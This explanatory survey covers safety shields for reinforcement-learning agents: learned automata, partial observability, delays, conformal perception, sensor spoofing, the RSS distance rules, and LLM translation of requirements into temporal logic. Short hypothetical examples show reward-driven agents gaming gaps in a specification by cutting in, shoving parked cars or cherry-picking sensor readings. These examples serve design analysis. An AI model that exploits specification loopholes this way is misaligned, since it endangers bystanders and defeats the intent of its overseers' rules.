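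Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, extend the idea to Atari games. They train a separate policy to keep violations low and use it as the backup when the shield overrides the agent, which is better than a random action. They also train safety critics, networks that estimate the danger beyond the last imagined step, so the shield can look further ahead without simulating more steps. They give statistical bounds on the probability of predicting a violation correctly. Sampling more imagined futures reduces the sampling error, but not the error of the model that produces them.

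### Learning an automaton

A neural network is hard to inspect, and its errors have no known bound. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that instead learns a small automaton and computes an ordinary shield from it. The algorithm starts with a tree of every sequence of events the agent has experienced, then merges branches that behave alike. Merging lets the shield generalize. If the agent has crashed after turning left in one situation, the shield can block left turns in situations merged with that one before the agent crashes there too.

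When there is little data, the algorithm can merge situations that are actually different, because nothing observed so far distinguishes them. The shield would then block many harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if the same sufficiently long sequence of events has followed both. They also treat any action the agent has not yet tried as safe, because otherwise the shield would block every new action and the agent could learn nothing. This works like the paradise state, but for untried actions.

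In all seven test environments, the shielded agents had the fewest training episodes with safety violations. The reduction was 77% in a car-racing game but 20% (from 6,996 episodes to 5,623) in a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot. In a taxi game, controllers trained with a shield were safe in 100% of test episodes, compared with 57% for those trained without one. In the grid, they were slightly less safe than those trained without a shield (73% compared with 80%) and earned less reward. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield also blocked useful exploration.

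The guarantee holds only in the limit, once the automaton allows everything the environment can do. The method also assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the outcome, and that the shield can observe the environment's action. In the tank, for example, the shield must observe how much water flows in and out each second.

### Data that the shield prevents

The algorithm that learns the automaton provably finds a correct model once its data include a certain "characteristic set" of sequences. Waga and colleagues point out that the data may never include this set, however long the agent trains, because the shield keeps the agent from trying some of the actions involved. Errors in the shield may therefore go uncorrected.

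They argue that the shield will still become safe despite this. If the agent eventually tries every action that the shield permits, the data will cover everything that can happen under the shield, and the shield will block all the unsafe actions. If the shield wrongly permits an action, the agent sooner or later tries it and has an accident, and the next version of the shield blocks it. But if the shield wrongly blocks an action, the agent never tries it, so the error stays unless data from elsewhere happen to undo the merge that caused it.

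Interval models have the opposite default. Without samples, the interval for a transition runs from 0 to 1, so the shield must assume that an untried action might crash with probability 1. A shield that began with no data and learned only from its own agent would not certify any action that might be risky, so it would collect no new data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by sampling every action in a simulator before building the shield.

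He and colleagues ran into the same problem with their neural network. If the untrained network happens to label every state unsafe, the shield confines the agent to a few states and the network never improves. They therefore begin with the shield switched off. On the grid, it is off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and always on after episode 30. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained this way consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start, but they had no protection at the very beginning, when they had learned the least. In a related result, the agent that used their look-ahead shield never entered an unsafe cell on the grid, and its own model of the environment predicted poorly, perhaps for that reason.

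### Learning about danger from safe places

An agent can learn how dangerous states behave without visiting them if what it observes in safe states also applies there. The tank's inflow does not depend on the water level, so an agent can measure it at 50 litres and use the result at 93. This requires a designer to know which quantities carry over.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert write a model with unknown quantities and prove once that the shield is safe for all their possible values. At run time, the shield only fills in bounds on the unknowns. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on a track with an unmeasured slope. A train moving at speed v with a guaranteed braking rate b can stop within v²/(2b). If the brakes provide 1 metre per second squared and the slope might cancel up to half of that, b is 0.5,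 and a train at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres.

The train can measure the slope's pull from its own motion, with random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the tolerated chance of a wrong bound is one in a million. After one reading, the shield must add a margin of 0.95, which makes the reading useless. After 100 independent readings, the margin falls to 0.095. If those readings average zero and the slope is uniform, the braking distance drops from 400 metres to 221. If the slope varies, the expert states how much it can change per metre, and the shield widens the margin for readings taken further away.

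Each such inference uses up part of a safety budget, which limits the total probability of a wrong bound. (A violation budget is instead used up by risky actions.) Once the safety budget is gone, the bounds stop improving, but the agent can continue indefinitely under the last ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The proof assumes that the model covers everything the real system can do, that the measurement errors follow the stated distribution, and that the starting state satisfies the model's assumptions.

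It also prevents the agent from cherry-picking readings. An agent rewarded for driving fast could otherwise take 20 readings and keep the most favourable. If each reading gave a bound with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least one of the 20 bounds would be wrong 64% of the time. The part of the agent that decides which readings to combine therefore cannot see their values, and it may use each reading only once.

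In four case studies, the shielded agents never crashed, while unshielded agents crashed between about 94 and 987 times during training. Learning at run time also improved performance. In a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, the adaptive shield earned a reward of 6.6, against 4.5 with fixed cautious bounds and 6.7 without a shield. In another task, a robot had to find a bridge at night. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank, but with fixed bounds it never learned to cross. The simulators met the assumptions of the proofs, so the absence of crashes is little evidence of how safe a train would be if its engineers had misjudged the measurement error. Somebody also has to write the model and, in harder cases, help with the proof.

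Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, need less expert knowledge. They assume a linear MDP, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and only the weights are unknown, so samples from one state help estimate the probabilities in others. The method fits the weights to the data, subtracts a margin that is larger where samples are sparse, and searches for a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, a probabilistic analogue of the winning region.

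The search picks a set because it looks safe in the data, so the same data cannot then certify that it is safe. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require a second, independent data set for certification, collected under a fixed policy that does not depend on what the learner has found. Each update of the shield requires a new certification data set.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a car that must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the safe range throughout. With it, all 30 did under each of two learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. Thirty safe runs out of 30 are still consistent with a true rate of unsafe runs of up to 11.6% at the 95% confidence level, and the researchers set the margin with a tuning parameter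 instead of using the value the theory prescribes. The method needs a safe set to start from, a finite list of actions and few state variables. They assume linearity to make the computation manageable and do not claim that physical systems are linear.

### When the dynamics drift

These guarantees apply only to the environment that produced the data. Suppose 10,000 trials of a move produced no crashes, and then a new tower changes the wind so that the true crash risk becomes 2%. The interval's upper bound is still 0.037%. If the engineer simply adds new data to the old, the shield reacts more slowly the more data it already has. Here, 100 further trials with two crashes would raise the upper bound to only about 0.07%, while those 100 trials alone would give an interval from 0.24% to 7%.

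Discarding old data helps, but it limits how permissive the shield can become. If the engineer keeps only the last 1,000 trials of each move, the upper bound on that move's risk never falls below 0.37%, even at the 95% confidence level normally used for a single interval. Twenty such moves have a worst-case risk of 7%, so the shield can never certify them under a 5% limit.

In the parametric approach, the bounds on unknown quantities only tighten during an episode, because Feng and colleagues assume that these quantities stay constant. If a train's brakes wear, the bound on its braking response therefore stays as tight as it was before the wear. The environment can differ between episodes, since each one starts with fresh bounds and a fresh safety budget. A designer could handle slow wear the way Feng and colleagues handle distance along the track, by setting a limit on how fast the brakes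 can deteriorate and widening the margin as a measurement ages. An engineer may be able to justify that limit from maintenance records.

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest an optional rule that replaces the old safe set only if the new one contains it, so that noise in a few samples does not shrink the set. In a drifting environment, the safe set may really have shrunk, and the rule would then leave the shield using the outdated one.

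Drift can also remove a danger. If a shield has learned to keep the drone out of a cell because of a crane, the drone collects no data there after the crane is gone. The shield therefore keeps blocking the cell until someone checks it again, by inspection or by a flight outside the shield's control.

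## What if the shield misreads the current state?

A shield looks up the allowed actions for whatever state its sensors report. A wrong reading, such as a gauge that shows 93 litres when the tank holds 95, can therefore lead to an accident even if the model and the specification are correct.

The usual remedy is to replace the reported state with a set of states the agent could be in, and to permit only actions that are safe in all of them. The guarantee then depends on whether the set contains the true state, which is easier to ensure with an imprecise or delayed sensor than with a neural network that sometimes gives a wrong answer.

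### Tracking every possible state

Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres. A reading of 92 means the tank holds between 90 and 94 litres. Opening the valve is safe only up to 93, so a shield that used this reading alone would block it. But if the gauge showed 91 a second earlier, the tank held at most 93 litres at that point, and with the valve closed the level cannot have risen since. The tank therefore holds between 90 and 93 litres, and the shield can let the agent open the valve.

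Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields on this kind of bookkeeping. They describe the environment as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The shield keeps a set B of all states that fit the history. After action a and observation z, the new set is

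```
B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }
```

The shield needs an action that is safe in every state in the set, and there may be none even if each state is safe on its own. For example, a tank whose valve has been closed for three seconds is in the winning region at both 1 litre and 95 litres, but the shield blocks keeping the valve closed at 1 litre and opening it at 95. If the set contains both levels, no action is safe. The designer therefore has to solve the game over sets of states, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states form 1,023 non-empty sets, and 20 states form more than a million.

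Carr and colleagues tested the method in six grid worlds where the agent observes little. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing where it started or exactly how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. On average across the six worlds, agents without a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states did not make it safe, because the set describes where the agent may be, not what its next action may cause. In another world, the agent flees a faster robot and can scan the grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two directions because the robot might be there, the agent scanned, which shrinks the set of possible states.

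The guarantee needs no probabilities. For a rule that only forbids bad states, Carr and colleagues prove that a conservative model is enough, just as it is when the agent observes the state directly. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model's transitions must be exactly right, since otherwise the shield might rely on a route that does not exist. Both results assume that the observation model is correct. If the gauge can be off by 3 litres, a reading of 91 may come from a tank that holds 94. The set of 89 to 93 excludes this level, so the shield permits an opening that can cause an overflow.

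Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, shorten the computation by splitting the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a maze. Each part has its own shield and its own set of possible states, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For one with 401 states, it took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield timed out. Carr et al. warn that a shielded agent may still violate the specification if the model's graph, meaning its list of possible transitions, differs from the real one.

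### Acting on old information

Accurate sensor readings can also arrive late. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for a known worst-case delay. With a delay of two steps, the shield has the state from two steps ago and the actions chosen since, but not what the environment did. It permits an action only if the action is safe for everything the environment could have done in those two steps.

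If the tank's gauge reports one second late and the valve is open, the tank may already hold 98 litres when the gauge reads 96. The shield doesn't let the valve stay open at 98 litres, so the agent has to close it at a reading of 96, or at 94 if the delay is two seconds. The limit for opening the valve stays at 93, because the level cannot rise while the valve is closed.

The computation can grow exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep it manageable by solving the game for a short delay and removing every state that is already lost before lengthening the delay. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps (1.5 seconds of driving).

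The shields were tested in the driving simulator CARLA, with its standard driver made more reckless. The model lets a pedestrian move 1 metre in any direction in each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps the shield must allow for someone 3 metres from the last observed position. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield braked. It prevented every collision at a pedestrian crossing and at an intersection with another car, although at the crossing, rounding in the model occasionally left it with no action it could certify as safe.

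Delay also reduces performance. In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. It scored 42.5 on average without a delay and 26.8 with a delay of three steps, while the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. The guarantee no longer holds if a reading arrives later than the assumed worst case, but the system can detect this if the sensor timestamps every reading.

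### When perception is sometimes wrong

Position error is harder to bound for an aircraft that steers by camera, because a neural network estimates the position from each image and nobody can list in advance the images for which the network's estimate will be wrong. The only set certain to contain the true position is therefore the set of all positions. Conformal prediction produces a smaller set that contains the true position with a chosen probability.

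Suppose an engineer has 99 images with known positions, none of them used to train the network. Each image gets a score that is higher when the network's prediction is worse, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true position. For 95% confidence, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score, say 0.8. For a new image, the predicted set contains every position with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives 50% to "centre", 35% to "slightly left" and 15% to "far left", the set contains the first two.

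This works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, as long as the new image and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the general rule: with n calibration images and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score with rank

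```
⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉
```

where the brackets mean rounding up.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield computed as if perception were perfect. The conformal shield permits an action only if the original shield allows it in every state in the predicted set. This method doesn't require a model of how a position turns into an image.

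Scarbro and colleagues' case study uses a small simulated robot with a camera to imitate an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The robot's state combines one of five distances from the line with one of three headings, and it can go left, right or straight. A run fails if the robot leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and gets stuck if the shield permits no action. They calculated the probability of each outcome for runs of up to 30 steps.

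The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that relied on the network's best guess. At 95% confidence, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the best-guess shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures at these two levels therefore comes from runs in which the robot got stuck before it could fail.

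The 95% coverage is an average over the calibration images, and a shield changes which images the agent encounters. Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from near the centre line, where the set contains the true state 99% of the time, and 10% come from the edge, where it contains the true state 59% of the time. The average is 95%, but for an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, it falls to 79%. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration images under the shield, rebuilding the sets and repeating the process, but they leave this to future work, so their shield does not yet have the guarantee they aim for.

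Control engineers face the same difficulty with safety filters, which are much like shields. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) warns that conformal guarantees may fail when the agent's own actions shift the data, and suggests falling back on a more conservative filter when the robot's inferences are poor. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method for adjusting, during operation, the point at which a filter takes over from the agent. Adaptive conformal inference controls the long-run share of errors but does not limit the chance of an error on a particular trip.

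### One step and a whole mission

Conformal prediction gives its guarantee for one image at a time. Suppose each predicted set misses the true state 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is

```
1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

or about 63%. A miss need not cause a crash, because the permitted action may also be safe in the true state and the next image may correct the error.

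In practice, misses are rarely independent. If fog spoils every image on one trip in a hundred and the other trips are clear, the miss rate per image is still 1%, but only 1% of trips contain a miss. On those trips, the shield uses the wrong states throughout, which is much more dangerous than a single bad image. An engineer who doesn't know how misses cluster can conclude only that the chance of a miss during the mission is between 1% and 100%.

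Keeping the chance of any miss over 100 independent steps to 1% requires each set to miss only about 0.01% of the time. This takes at least 9,999 calibration images, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, and the set has to contain every state. Scarbro and colleagues had 825 calibration images, which can support a miss rate of 0.12% at best, or 11% over 100 steps. Lowering the miss rate would also make the sets larger, and the robot was already getting stuck at 99% coverage.

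Calibrating on whole sequences of steps avoids the multiplication. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* does this for a shield meant to prevent spills, which limits the probability that the shield accepts a sequence of actions that causes a spill. Each sequence counts as one data point, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 sequences, recorded under conditions like those of deployment.

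Feng and colleagues' safety budget also covers a whole run, but only because their shield can keep using its last bounds after the budget runs out. A shield for an aircraft on a taxiway cannot do this, since an old estimate of the aircraft's position soon becomes useless.

Perfect perception does not close the gap either. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ and the agent never gets stuck, the risk over n steps is at most

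```
1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ
```

At λ = 10%, the strictest setting in the study, the bound for 30 steps is 96%. The study has no equivalent theorem for imperfect perception.

### Estimating how perception errs

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate how often the network gives each answer in each true state. They put a confidence interval around each rate to allow for limited data. The shield does not change these rates. For example, a shielded aircraft may visit the edge of the taxiway more often than the calibration data suggest, but the network's error rate there stays the same. The intervals do not cover conditions that change the rates, such as rain on a camera calibrated in sunshine, unless the new rates happen to fall inside.

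The shield uses these intervals and the history to compute a range of beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state. It permits an action only if, under every belief in the range, the probability that a shield with perfect perception would allow it is at least β.

In their worked example there are two states, and the state does not change during the step. The probability b of being in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an answer that has a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is

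```
b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂)
```

The lowest probability of state 1 is 0.28 / 0.52, or 54%, which comes from b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. The highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

Calculating the exact range of possible beliefs becomes intractable after a few steps, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a box with an upper and a lower limit for each state's probability. The box may contain impossible beliefs, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe. They also tried a version that tracks 500 sampled beliefs, which needs less computation but does not guarantee safety.

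They compared five shields on four tasks: the taxiway, a maze with 50 states and only three possible observations, balancing a pole on a cart, and a vehicle that must avoid an obstacle without running out of fuel. The table gives results for the taxiway (20 steps) and the maze (25 steps), with each shield set to the threshold where it failed least in 200 runs.

| Shield | Taxiway: failed | Taxiway: stuck | Maze: failed | Maze: stuck |
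|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the current observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Tracks every possible state | few | almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Tracks one belief from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Tracks 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Tracks the full range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Carr and colleagues proposed the shield in the second row. It treats a state with a 0.01% probability like one with 49%, so on the taxiway, where the network can confuse many positions, it finds no action that is safe in all of them. Using the full range of beliefs is a better compromise, and its advantage over the single belief on the taxiway is about twice the standard error. Even so, about a quarter of the taxiway runs failed within 20 steps. These failures come only from perception errors, because the underlying shield permits only actions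 that are certain to be safe in the true state.

The other two tasks show the method's limits. On the cart, observations almost identify the state, and every shield that could run completed 97% to 99% of runs at its best setting. In the fuel task, computing the full range of beliefs was too slow, and the shield with sampled beliefs blocked every run at the setting with the fewest failures. The simplest shield, which uses only the current observation, completed about 97% of these runs at a low threshold.

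Scarbro and Mangal also prove that, if the intervals contain the true error rates, the agent in these tasks stays safe for a whole mission of H steps with a probability of at least β^H. On the taxiway with β = 0.95, this bound is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while 66% of runs avoided failure. In the maze, the bound was 28% and 94% of runs avoided failure. The bound is valid but too weak to certify an aircraft as safe.

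In a separate taxiway test with the perception data from the 2025 study, the conformal shield at its most cautious failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The shield with the full range of beliefs failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the setting that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and the single-belief shield 38%. The test assumed that the calibration data matched deployment, so it did not examine the interval method under the mismatch that motivated it.

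### Manipulated sensors

Scarbro and Mangal also searched within the intervals for the error rates that made the agent fail most often. On the taxiway, this raised failures only from 25.5% to 27% under the full-range shield, but from 26.5% to 34.5% under the sampled version. An attacker who can rewrite a sensor's readings could cause error rates outside these intervals.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, therefore assume that the attacker controls at most s of the drone's p sensors and can make those sensors report anything. The filter considers every set of p − s sensors it could rely on. If a set's recent readings fit the drone's equations of motion, the filter keeps the state they imply. It then issues the command closest to the original that is safe in every state it kept.

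If a tank has two gauges, one of which may be false, and they read 80 and 95 litres, either level is possible, so a closed valve has to stay closed. If a third gauge also reads 95, the level must be 95, provided that at most one gauge is false. But if the attacker controls two gauges when the designer allowed for one, two matching false readings can lead the shield to rule out the true level.

In flight tests with a virtual fence, a drone under attack behaved unsafely without the filter and safely with it. The proof assumes that the honest sensors' errors stay within a known bound and that a safe command always exists. Tan and colleagues say that the second assumption is hard to verify and that some attacks leave no safe command. In the tank, no safe command would exist if the two gauges read 1 and 95 litres. When the drone faced such an attack, it switched to a zero-velocity command. *Secure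 Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the guarantee to general nonlinear systems, with a numerical test on a unicycle model.

Learned defences do not need a limit on the number of false sensors, but they provide no proof of safety. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) trains a detector that hands control to a backup policy when small changes to the agent's inputs are about to cause a failure. The defence worked well against the attacks in its tests. It has no verifiable guarantee because there may be states from which no policy can recover, and because the detector is trained only on attacks that its developers had already found.

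## Why is it hard to write a complete safety specification?

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a shield enforces only what its specification contains. In the lava world of Pranger and Könighofer, the whole specification is one formula for the lowest probability of ever reaching a state labeled "AgentLava". That is enough in a grid where lava is the only hazard. A real street has many more hazards, and a shield would not guard against any that its specification left out.

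A gap in the rules can matter much more when an agent is trained than when it acts at random. Suppose a drone has 1,000 possible routes, and ten of them pass low over a school playground, which no rule forbids. An agent that picks routes at random takes one of the ten on 1% of its flights. If one of the ten is the fastest route the shield permits, an agent trained for speed takes it on every flight. The shield may even have led the agent to this route by blocking a faster one that passed too close to a building.

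### How far behind the car ahead?

Driving shows how much detail a single safety rule can require. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a self-driving car can check as it drives. The paper starts with five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. It then turns these into formulas.

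For the first, the rear car must be able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. In the worst case the rear car is speeding up when this happens, and continues to do so for the whole response time ρ. The minimum distance is

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)
```

or 0 if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time, b is the braking it is sure to manage afterwards, and B is the hardest braking the rule expects from the car ahead.

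Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car speeds up to 23 m/s and covers 21.5 metres before it brakes. It then needs 23²/8, or 66.1 metres, to stop. The car ahead can stop in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The minimum distance is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. If b is 6 m/s² instead, the minimum distance is about 41 metres.

When the gap shrinks below the minimum, the car must start braking within the response time, at b or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

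### Four kinds of fault

A shield can fail because its specification is missing a requirement. Suppose a driving shield enforces only a safe following distance, and the agent is rewarded for speed. The agent can overtake a car and cut in just ahead of it. The car behind is now much too close, but the shield does not intervene because its rule covers only the distance to the car in front. For this reason, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a separate rule against cutting in.

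A specification may include the right requirement but formalise it wrongly. The proof of the distance formula assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the rear car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, modelled the manoeuvre and found that the formula fails without this assumption, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the speeds, response time and acceleration stay as in the example, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres. But the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the response time and by another 6.1 before the two speeds are equal, so the rear car needs 9.6 metres. If it starts 5 metres behind, it hits the car ahead while both are moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind that of the other car. Koopman and colleagues add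 a second formula for this case.

A label may not match what it names. Suppose the specification is "never collision", and the software sets the "collision" flag when the sensor that fires the airbags detects a jolt. Scraping a parked car or nudging a cyclist at walking pace doesn't set the flag. A shield that keeps the flag from being set permits both, and an agent rewarded for parking quickly may learn to push other cars aside. The sensor works as its designers intended, so the fault is in how the label defines a collision.

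Lastly, somebody has to choose the numbers, and may have no good grounds for doing so. Choosing 6 instead of 4 for b changes the minimum distance by 22 metres. The table shows how this affects traffic if every car is 4.5 metres long, travels at 20 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car brakes at | Car ahead brakes at up to | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
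|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m | 1,600 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m | 1,070 |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 66 m | 1,030 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 88 m | 780 |

The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming no limit on that braking is the safest choice, but it means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Logic alone can't determine that balance. The risk thresholds in probabilistic shields have the same problem. Pranger and Könighofer train agents with limits of 1% and 0.1%, which keep the agent at different distances from the lava, but their method provides no way to decide which limit is right.

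### What the distance rule leaves out

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has had more scrutiny than most safety specifications and is still in use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on it. Koopman and colleagues, supported by Intel, a partner in the project, confirmed the distance formula for ordinary situations and then listed conditions in which it could fail. Brakes fade when they overheat or get wet. Steering through a curve uses some of the tyres' grip, and a downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance. A boulder may fall in front of the car ahead and stop it faster than any brakes could. The car ahead may also swerve away and reveal a much slower one.

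Assuming the worst case for all of these is hardly practical. With both cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum distance of about 40 metres on a good road, but 695 metres if the rear car is on ice while the car ahead still has grip. A gap that large would be unacceptable on a dry day.

One proposal is to split the driving conditions into many small domains, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "ice on a hill", and prove the safety rule separately for each with its own parameter values. Each proof holds only if the car correctly identifies which domain it is in. If its sensors miss a patch of ice, it will assume the wrong domain, so part of the specification problem becomes a perception problem.

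Some safety specifications leave out hazards deliberately. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the driving rules of that name, notes that the rules assume no comet strikes the road. If one does, the car isn't to blame for the crash, and the same reasoning applies when another driver cuts in recklessly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promised only that the car would not cause accidents, not that it would never be in one. This makes the task manageable, although it may matter little to a passenger whether the car caused the crash.

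### Safe and useless

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave up on absolute safety because, on a motorway with other cars on every side, no action is safe against everything the others might do. A car could be absolutely safe only by staying off the motorway, for example by remaining in a parking lot.

Requiring the car to eventually arrive would rule out staying in the parking lot forever. But this is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can violate it.

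Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, are hard to enforce at run time. A drone waiting at its depot can always wait another minute without making delivery impossible, so a shield that blocks only actions that make delivery impossible may let it wait forever. The shield could force take-off after ten minutes, but a limit of eleven or twelve would also work. Any limit can be extended to give a more permissive shield, but a shield that permits every finite wait also permits waiting forever. Liveness properties therefore generally have no single most permissive shield, whereas safety properties always do.

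Liveness also requires more of the model, because extra moves in the model that are harmless under a safety rule can mislead a shield that has to reach a goal. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) say in *Follow the STARs* that a shield for both safety and liveness would need an abstraction that overestimates the possible moves for safety and underestimates them for liveness, which they leave to future work.

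Most designers rely on the reward to get the agent to move toward its goal. This often works but isn't guaranteed to, and a strict shield can block every route to the goal. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the shield keeps the agent out of states from which it can't reach the goal. For example, the shield stops a drone from letting its battery run too low to reach its destination. If the agent also takes a random action occasionally, it will eventually reach the goal, but an agent that has stopped exploring may not.

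Anand and colleagues enforce liveness directly, in a post-shield for policies that choose actions probabilistically. They first compute a template of the moves the agent must keep making in particular states to reach its goal again and again. The shield then tracks the agent's history and shifts probability towards the moves it has neglected, with a parameter that sets how strongly. An operator could raise this parameter when a robot's battery is low and it must recharge soon, and lower it when there is no hurry. They prove that the agent meets its goal and that, if it can get from any state in the winning region to any other, a low enough setting loses almost no reward. They demonstrated the shield on a small simulated factory robot.

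A requirement that a drone "eventually" arrive may still allow a very long delay. A deadline is more useful to a customer, and an ordinary shield can enforce it. But a drone that must arrive within 30 minutes in any wind may have no safe way to comply.

### Translating requirements into logic

Engineers usually receive requirements in ordinary language, and turning them into temporal logic takes expertise. Language models can now do much of this work. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on the first try ranged from 63% (GPT 5-mini) to 83% (GPT 5.2).

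The hardest requirement was short. It permitted a manual override except under two special conditions, here e and h. GPT 5-mini wrote

```
G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)
```

where a means that automatic control is on and p that the override is permitted. If e holds, the left side of the arrow is false, and the whole formula is true whatever happens next. A shield built from it would never stop an override under either condition. What the formula lacks is the prohibition itself, G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were right.

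The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated. Both kinds of error tend to make a shield too permissive, and they are hard to spot because a shield that never intervenes could be either too permissive or unnecessary.

A specification can also be too strict. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a requirement that a navigation system "will be set" to one of four modes. GPT-4o left out "eventually" when translating it, so the formula required the change at once. A shield with this rule might block harmless behaviour, or it might be impossible to build. On 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas needed, but it got only 49 formulas right because it had trouble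 combining those statements.

Ma and colleagues therefore had the model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and statements, which an ordinary program checked and turned into a formula. This raised accuracy substantially, to 88.4%, but if ten rules each had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, there would be only a 29% chance that all ten were right.

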